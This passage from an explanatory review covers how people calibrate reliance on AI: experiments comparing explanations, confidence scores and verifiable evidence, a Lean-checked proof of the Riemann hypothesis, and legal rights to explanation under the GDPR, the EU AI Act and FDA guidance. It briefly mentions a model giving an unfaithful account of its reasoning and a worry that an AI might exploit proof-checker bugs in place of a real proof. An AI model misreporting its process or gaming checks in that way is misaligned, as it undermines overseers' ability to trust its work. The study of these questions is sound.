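| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
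| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations were better at both accepting its right answers and correcting its wrong ones, so persuasion cannot explain the result. They were also the only group to score above the AI's 60%.

Cohen and colleagues propose that different tasks need different support. A written explanation of a logic question is in the same form as the question, so a reader can compare them line by line. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes.

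This is a reasonable proposal, but the quality of the probabilities could explain much of the contrast. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities could have given people little warning of errors. In the second experiment, the probabilities came from a network trained on that type of puzzle, and the success of the simple rule shows that they contained useful information. The researchers acknowledge that the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities all differed between the two experiments. The paper also gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected errors on the logic questions, which suggests that one was copied by mistake.

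The expert's explanations, which did poorly here, came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where they had also added nothing significant to confidence scores. One of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A person who sets out to defend a wrong answer may hide a gap in the reasoning that an AI arguing for its own mistake might leave visible. Nobody has tested this directly.

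### Confidence and explanations in a quiz tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, using a system's record, confidence and explanations in the same competition. For each game, a team chose two AI teammates from a pool of programs that various people had built from language models.

In one part of the game, an AI could answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose its team points. The team could silence it for the rest of the game but could not see its answers in advance, so players had to judge it by its past answers. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing their AIs than the researchers estimate they would have by leaving them on. The teams gained 79% of the points that perfect timing would have earned. They rarely silenced an AI at the best time and usually did it too late, when its wrong answers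 may already have lost them points.

In the other part, the players agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 43% to 82%, while a randomly chosen AI was right 59% of the time. When players and AIs disagreed, picking the answer with the higher confidence was hardly better than guessing. Confidence scores from different AIs were also not comparable. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

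Explanations seem to have been more useful. Players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Coherent reasoning was a good sign that an AI's answer was correct, but players' choices correlated with quotations and wording that resembled the question. Citing evidence was one of the few features that predicted both correct answers and players' choices.

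Explanations were not assigned at random, so the study does not show that better explanations cause better decisions. An AI that cites clues may also be right more often or face easier questions. Players seldom mentioned either kind of information when they revised an answer. They cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of cases and their own knowledge in 35%, but explanations in only 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%.

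In the tournament, the same players made good use of an AI's record but gained almost nothing from its confidence scores. Both are capability information, so the result counts against any simple claim that capability information works better than process information.

### Surveys and pooled results

Wischnewski and colleagues' survey of 96 publications found somewhat more support for capability information. Displays of uncertainty, confidence scores and updates on a system's reliability generally helped people calibrate their trust, although some displays increased people's workload and unreliable ones led to overtrust. The results for explanations were mixed. Some visual explanations helped, some kinds helped more than others, and one experiment found a benefit only when the system was unreliable.

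This evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests. The survey summarises findings without calculating an average effect, and the studies of confidence and of explanations mostly used different tasks. The income experiment is counted as both a success for confidence and a failure for explanations, and the failure is based on nine people.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers research from 2012 to mid-2022. In about half of the papers, researchers tried to make systems more transparent, using explanations in 16 papers and confidence scores in 12. Most reported that trust became more appropriate, but people and AI together generally did not perform better. Such counts depend on what the reviewers treat as success. For example, they list the experiment by Bansal and colleagues among those in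 which explanations improved appropriate trust, but also cite it as evidence that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference to how well the combination did.

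### Why the results conflict

The quality of the confidence scores differed greatly between these experiments, and explanations compared best where the scores were poor.

| Experiment | Were the scores a good guide to accuracy? | Result for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No detectable effect (nine people) |
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes, after correction | No gain over scores alone |
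| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | To some extent | No significant difference from probabilities |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic | No, often high for wrong answers | 25.5 points better than probabilities |
| Gor and colleagues | No, when players and AIs disagreed | Associated with giving up wrong answers |
| Warren and colleagues | No, by design | No significant effect on reliance |

The experiment by Warren and colleagues is the exception, perhaps because participants could read the documents themselves. Six comparisons are too few to establish the pattern, but it makes sense, because an explanation can add little to a good score, while users who see a bad score need some other way to find the mistakes.

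The results also depend on whether people and the system make the same errors. The best accuracy anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers is

1 − P(both are wrong).

On the beer reviews, the AI was wrong 16% of the time and people 18%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 3% of reviews, and someone who always knew which to follow would be right on about 97%. If people missed every review that the AI missed, accuracy could not exceed 84%, whatever people knew about the AI. The income experiment was close to this second case. In the quiz, by contrast, the question writers had looked for questions on which players and AIs had different strengths, and the player, the AI or both had the right answer 81% of the time.

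Overlap may also explain why explanations helped people when the AI was wrong about book reviews, the opposite of what happened on the other two tasks. In these cases, people were about 5 points more accurate with an explanation of the AI's recommendation than with the score alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews by themselves. After seeing several obvious errors, participants may have learned to discount its explanations.

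They could learn this because the researchers told them after every review whether they had been right. Feedback shows every participant how well the system performs, including those who are supposed to receive only process information. An experiment with feedback may therefore understate how much either kind of information would affect someone who never learns the right answers.

Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence score. Opinions alone would have favored the explanations, but they did not make participants significantly more accurate.

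*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* measured only opinions. 418 people in the UK rated a skin-cancer program's predictions for 15 images. Everyone saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. Beforehand, some participants also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the program's prediction a great deal. Knowing this had a small, inconsistent effect on ratings of single predictions. It had no clear effect on trust in the program as a whole once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as how readily they trust AI.

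In the study, the set of images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration on average, compared with 3% for the introduction. The paper interprets this as a sign that people noticed how well the program was doing. But calibration here is the gap between a person's rating and the program's accuracy, so it changes with the program's accuracy on each set of images even if the ratings stay the same. The images and the introduction explained similar shares of the variation in the ratings themselves, about 6% and 5%. Participants never had to act on a prediction, so the study did not test whether a warning about limitations would have stopped anyone from following a wrong one.

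## Checking the answer instead of judging the system

Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues could open the documents behind the model's verdict and check whether the claim was true, so they did not have to judge the model itself. This is verification, which means checking an output directly, whatever one thinks of the system that produced it.

Checking an answer can justify accepting it even when the system is usually wrong. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a hypothetical program that picks the right label for a picture from 1,000 possibilities only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time should ignore the program if she knows only its record. But if she can always tell when its answer is right, she can accept those answers and work out the rest herself, which makes her right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of cases.

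### Reasons for an answer and accounts of a process

An explanation can describe how a system reached its answer, or it can give reasons to think the answer is right. The model that described carrying the one when it added 36 and 59 gave an unfaithful account of its process, but anyone who repeats those steps will see that the answer is 95. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be a good way to check a particular answer, even though it is a poor guide to how the system will do on other cases.

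People also often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards with slower reasoning, a point Fok and Weld cite from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The justification misdescribes how they found the answer but may still show that the answer is correct. Conversely, a list of every numerical weight in a large statistical model is a faithful account of how the model works, but almost nobody could use it to check a prediction.

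Users often fail to separate the two. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its supporting details described, somewhat faithfully, how it had reached the answer. This mistake does little harm if users check the details, but it can mislead them if they take the details as a sign of a sound process and don't check.

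### Explanations that allow checking

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. They count decisions as improved only when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

Suppose a program reports that a maze has a way out. A user who sees only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the program also draws the route, she can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each link.

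Some checks work in only one direction. A line that crosses a wall shows that this route fails, but the maze may still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them doesn't show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect users would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a user check the answer. If a program highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted biography of Einstein, the user can confirm where he was born. If it highlights a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects, she still can't tell whether the review is positive, because the next paragraph may call the film terrible.

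As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but the gain was just as large when people saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score.

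This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. They counted written arguments about law-school admission questions as not allowing verification. Yet in a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who read an AI's arguments on such questions outperformed the AI. One could reply that readers can check these arguments line by line, but if we decide whether an explanation is checkable by whether it helped, no result could count against the thesis.

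### Changing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the difficulty of checking in advance. In five experiments with 731 people in total, they used mazes with four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people found it alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which always went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

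The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A drawn route saves little effort in a small maze, which people can solve easily, but a lot in a large one. As predicted, drawn routes reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10. The researchers had also expected a reduction in mazes of 25 by 25, but did not find one.

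The best evidence comes from comparing two ways of presenting the same route. Some participants saw it drawn on the maze, while others read it as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Both versions contained the same information and were equally faithful, but the list took far more work to check. In medium and large mazes, participants with the list accepted more wrong answers than those with the drawing, and about as many as those with no explanation.

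In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer. In large mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Mazes are unusually well suited to checking, because anyone can recognise a wall and every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A chatbot's explanation for a wrong answer may contain no mistake that the user can see.

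### Links and documents

Chatbots can also help users check an answer by linking to sources. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people and hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw prepared answers from an imaginary chatbot, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

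| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, which is the effect persuasion would have. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. Links also made people more confident in their answers even when the chatbot was wrong, so people probably took them partly as a sign of credibility. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but invented or irrelevant ones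 might have increased overreliance.

Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In the table, the explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right a share *s* of the time, the explanation would make them more accurate overall when

6.5*s* > 8.7(1 − *s*), which means *s* > 0.57.

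Most chatbots that people use for simple facts probably exceed this figure. Adding explanations could therefore raise users' average accuracy while making users worse at catching the chatbot's mistakes.

People seem to check more when the evidence is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the model's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three of the 208 opened none. The tasks and instructions also differed from those in Kim and colleagues' study, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

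Written explanations reduced this checking. Without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Yet those two groups did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, possibly because their explanations referred to specific parts of the documents.

Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the system more reported using its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26), while those who trusted it less reported using the evidence more (−0.29). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes these as correlations with self-reported reliance, but the questionnaire measured trust. Both correlations are weak, and they don't show whether distrust led people to use the evidence or using the evidence led them to distrust the system. One participant described checking because of distrust: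 "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared original documents with shorter substitutes. They asked 162 people to check details, such as where a study took place, that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 70% of the details were correct. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the AI's answer, and a third group had an explanation by a language model. The last column below is an estimate from the researchers' averages.

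| Support | Time per correct judgment | Judged correctly | Accepted the AI's answer | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

People who saw the explanation missed many errors, but they also accepted nearly all the correct answers, which were more common, so the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Someone who uses the AI to build a medical dataset may care far more about the errors.

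The explanations were unfairly persuasive, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations from a real check might have helped participants more. People who used the paragraphs tended to reject too many answers that summarised or combined information from across an article. For these answers, people with the whole article were the most accurate, though their lead over people with paragraphs was not statistically significant.

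*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated evidence from verdicts more finely. Participants judged whether sentences by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this participants saw. The table compares six of the nine forms of help with no help, for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

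| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Higher | Lower |
| Opposing cases for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

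Only search results with quotations made people significantly more accurate overall. When the AI was right, they raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the search results and 61.5% without them. The full set of reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to around 85% when the AI was right, but lowered it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel the benefit.

The AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences, less often than the people it was helping. Its quotations were still useful because people could read them and reach a different conclusion from the AI's.

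### Findings that checkability does not explain

People may not check an answer even when they can. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them, so finding the mistake took almost no work. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Another was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the explanation gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People still accepted these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

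In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that splits a chatbot's answer about research papers into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the papers. It also marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer omits. When 26 researchers used it to edit text written by a language model, they trusted the model less than when they had ordinary citations, but they changed about as much of the text. Some found the interface cluttered, and time was limited. The amount of editing also does not show whether the researchers corrected the right things.

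Practice can also make help with checking unnecessary. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with the same pool of people, by then more experienced, participants without help had become much more accurate. Quotations no longer gave a significant advantage over having no help, and the display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made participants less accurate.

Most of these results can be explained by the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment received the same payment whether they were right or wrong, the researchers using *PaperTrail* faced a tiring task, and experienced fact-checkers may have been able to find the evidence themselves. But these explanations come after the fact, and a theory based on checkability alone would not have predicted the results. Designers therefore need to test whether people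 use the evidence they are given.

People and AI can also do better together without verification. Jain and colleagues tried accepting the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and giving the remaining sentences to people, who worked without its help. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. Nobody checked the AI's confident verdicts, and the gain came from accurate information about what the AI could do. Showing people the quotations for the remaining sentences raised the figure to 91.3%.

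### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics provides an extreme case of verification. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge released the proof only as source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

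The code is 17 million lines long. Someone reading one line per second without a break would need about 197 days to get through it, and would still have to understand it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. We can accept the result without knowing how often Claude's proofs are correct or how Claude found this one, because an invalid step would fail the check no matter who wrote it.

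The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds: the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several checkers accept it. Anyone who relies on this certification still has to trust the statement and the checkers.

The statement matters because a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would not settle the Riemann hypothesis. People can read it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files contain the whole claim, while the other 175,185 support it. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version more than a year earlier, so nobody had to rely on Claude to define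 what it was proving. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption.

The checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every Lean proof must pass a check by a small component called the kernel. In 2026, powerful AI models helped people find bugs in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

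One defence is to run several checkers written by different people. As with Goldman's guru and his followers, agreement adds evidence only if the checkers would not all make the same mistake. Another is to prove that a checker is correct, as Breitner did with one that the communities used on the Riemann proof. Trust in a checker still rests partly on its record and partly on knowing how it works. But experts can examine a small program far more thoroughly than they can examine Claude, and the same program can check proofs from any source.

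### When checking costs too much

Most answers can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Suppose a program gives a borrower a 70% chance of repaying a loan. The bank may wait years for the outcome, and a default would not show that the forecast was wrong, because a 70% chance of repayment leaves a 30% chance of default. Only a record of many similar forecasts can show whether borrowers given a 70% chance repay about 70% of the time. Fok and Weld point out that such outcomes depend on factors that neither the person nor the AI can observe, so no explanation could fully verify the prediction.

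Some diagnoses have a decisive test, but it may be too risky or expensive to use on everyone. A biopsy can sometimes confirm a tumour, yet hospitals use scans partly to spare patients that procedure. A patient may also lack the knowledge to recognise a correct diagnosis, even with all the evidence.

An AI agent's work on a long task can be hard to check in full. If an agent spends a day rewriting a company's billing software, the owner can test whether the software handles familiar cases correctly, but reading every change might take her longer than doing the work herself. If one of 200 changes is harmful and she reads ten at random, she has only a 5% chance of seeing it. Jain and colleagues expect checking to become harder as people give AI more complex work.

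Checking also becomes less productive as a system improves. If each check takes two minutes and never misses an error, a user needs an average of 40 minutes to find one when the system is wrong 5% of the time. When it is wrong 0.1% of the time, she needs more than 33 hours. That much checking may be worthwhile for chemotherapy doses but not for restaurant recommendations. A user who can check only some outputs has to choose which ones to accept unchecked. To choose, she needs to know how often the system fails on similar cases or have some reason to doubt how it reached a particular answer.

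## Reasons for explanation other than reliance

A loan officer who uses a credit program has to decide whether to rely on its ratings, but the applicant doesn't. If the bank refuses him, he may still want to know why, whether someone made a mistake, and what he can do about it.

Suppose the bank once tested the program by lending to everyone, and 90% of the people the program rated as bad risks failed to repay. If a default costs the bank far more than it earns from a repaid loan, this record gives the loan officer a good reason to refuse such applicants. But a refused applicant can learn from it only that about one in ten people with his rating would have repaid, not whether he is one of them.

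A bank might wrongly refuse an applicant a loan because his file contains someone else's unpaid debt. If the bank tells him it refused him over an unpaid debt, he will spot the mistake at once, since he knows he never borrowed the money. The loan officer could not have spotted it from the same explanation, because an unpaid debt is a good reason to refuse a loan.

The bank can also give the loan officer and the applicant different information. Some experiments found that explanations made users more likely to follow wrong advice. This is a reason to be careful about showing explanations to the officer before she decides, but not to withhold them from the applicant afterwards. The bank could give the officer the program's accuracy on similar applicants and give the applicant an explanation.

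The explanation he receives has to be faithful, however. If the program refused him because of his postcode but the bank blames his short credit history, he may spend two years building a longer one and be refused again. This adds to Rudin's case for interpretable models in decisions such as lending.

### Is an explanation owed?

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them to look after their own interests. She calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy. It is the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers, and to adapt one's behaviour to a set of rules. A refused applicant exercises it when he disputes the debt in his file, or when he pays off a credit card before applying again. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

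1. Informed self-advocacy is a weighty interest that most people share.
2. Opaque decisions threaten it, especially in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to avoid.
3. People need certain explanations to protect this interest.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

Therefore, people have a right to them, which limits how freely institutions may make decisions.

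None of the premises is about reliance, so if they are true, the bank owes the applicant an explanation even if it makes nobody's trust more accurate. Vredenburgh has in mind explanations about rules that are both causal and normative. The applicant might learn that the bank refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income, that his would have come to 45%, and why the bank considers the limit justified. He would not need a list of the program's calculations.

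The premise about institutions affects how far the right extends. Someone who dislikes a shop's film recommendations can ignore them, and someone refused by one bank can try another. But if every bank buys its scores from the same agency, an applicant cannot avoid a mistake in that agency's files by going to another bank.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. One reason to doubt the right is that people may instead be owed reliable and fair decisions, and explanations may be useful only if they help to produce them. Suppose one bank explains its refusals but refuses 10 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, while another explains nothing but refuses only four. An applicant who had to choose a bank before knowing the result would have good reason to choose the second. An explanation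 also does not make an unfair rule fair, and a regulator could check whether the second bank treats different groups fairly by comparing their results, without explaining any single decision.

But explanations can themselves improve outcomes. If five of the ten people wrongly refused by the first bank used its explanations to get the decision corrected, five mistakes would remain, one more than at the second bank. If seven did, only three would remain. On this view, whether a bank should explain its decisions depends on how many mistakes the explanations would correct and how much accuracy the bank would lose by providing them.

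A defender of the right can reply that good results for a population do not protect each person in it. An audit may show that a bank refuses too many people from one district, but it is unlikely to uncover one debt recorded under the wrong name. The four people wrongly refused by the second bank would also have no way of finding out that the bank had made a mistake. Even people whom the bank treats correctly need to know its rules to plan around them.

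This reply is convincing when a decision rests on personal records, as in lending, because the records may contain errors that the person concerned is best placed to find. It is weaker when nobody can state good criteria in advance. A committee that chooses research projects could make its decisions easy to explain by counting each applicant's publications, but it might then choose worse projects. That loss is not obviously tolerable, so the right to an explanation may be strong in lending but weak in research funding.

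### The €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what they must receive.

A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

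An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain properly, but the agency added nothing, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the order decided that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert proposed giving her the data used, the formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

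The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for another year.

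This is a right to information about the process, and it serves the person affected. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. CK's case shows why this is necessary, because the score she received did not match the assessment that led to her refusal. The right also lets her partly check the decision by comparing the data with what she knows about herself. A company could probably meet this standard without revealing how often its scores are right.

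Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. They must then give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The court or authority can therefore examine an explanation that the person affected could not fully verify. A country cannot make a general rule that excludes the right whenever a trade secret is at stake. The Court of Justice left CK's own dispute to the Austrian court.

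### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for the organisations that use AI (Article 13), the staff who oversee it (Article 14) and the people it affects (Article 86). These articles apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, although Article 86 covers only some of them. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

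| Provision | What it requires | Kind of information | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions covering accuracy and known limits, and enough transparency to interpret outputs | Mostly capability, some process | The deployer |
| Article 14 | Overseers able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs and override them | Mostly capability | The overseers, and through them the people at risk |
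| Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Process | The person affected |

The instructions under Article 13 must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, how the provider measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and describe its training data. A bank could learn from them that a credit program is less accurate for self-employed people, which a loan officer needs to know before relying on it to assess a self-employed applicant.

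Capability information can sometimes meet the requirement that deployers can interpret outputs, without an explanation of how the system produced them. A bank can interpret a credit score if it knows how often borrowers with that score repay. The provider also has to describe features that help explain the outputs, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness alone may achieve little, as the general warning in the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggests. Article 14's other requirements are more promising, particularly that overseers understand the system's limits, because this can help them decide which outputs to question.

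When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But the second person adds almost no protection if both defer to the system.

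Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain a decision that relied on it, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. This can include decisions a human makes with a program's help, which the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions may not cover. If other EU law already provides the same right, that law applies instead.

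The wording does not specify how much the deployer must reveal. A bank might tell an applicant that the program's score was decisive and that his debts were the main reason for the refusal, without explaining how the program produced the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people should also learn which data the system used and how the data led to the outcome, because the Court of Justice has already interpreted "meaningful" information this way.

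BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a failure to test a system properly, so that they can complain to the authorities. Such explanations would have to include some capability information too. An applicant who learned that nobody had tested the program on self-employed people would have grounds for a complaint even if he could not show that his own rating was wrong. BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines to settle such questions.

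### When the European rules apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit checks and recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

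The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date under the amended Article 113. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then. Someone refused credit by a machine in December 2026 can still ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

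Under the 2026 regulation, a system that is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect comes under the Act only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank might therefore never have to meet these requirements for a credit program it leaves unchanged.

### Clinical software in the United States

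American law gives software makers a reason to let doctors check recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some of this software. To be exempt, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software must support a health professional and let her independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, however good their explanations are.

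The exemption thus depends on giving the professional the means to check the recommendation. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and shows the treatment guideline it applied, along with the patient's weight, allergies and kidney function. A doctor can check these details against the patient's notes and decide whether the guideline fits. If the program shows only a drug name and a confidence of 95%, she has information about its capability but no basis for reviewing its recommendation.

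The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A doctor would then have information about the software's purpose, process and, if the description includes the validation results, capability.

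A doctor may not have time to review a recommendation even when the software displays everything needed to do so. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. A program that warns of sepsis in a premature baby could fail the independent-review requirement for this reason. The FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical, so developers will find it hard to predict where the limit lies.

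Developers can still sell software that doctors cannot check, but the FDA may then regulate it as a device. This makes sense, because outside scrutiny can partly replace the doctor's check. The weakness is that the exemption depends on whether the software is intended to let doctors check the basis of its recommendations, and doctors may not do so, just as most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. A doctor who accepts recommendations without reading their basis may therefore be relying on software that was exempted from device regulation because she was expected to check it.

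The rule serves patients only through their doctors, so a patient who wants to know why her doctor followed the software has to ask. Covington notes that the guidance does not cover tools for patients themselves, who would often lack the knowledge to review a medical recommendation.
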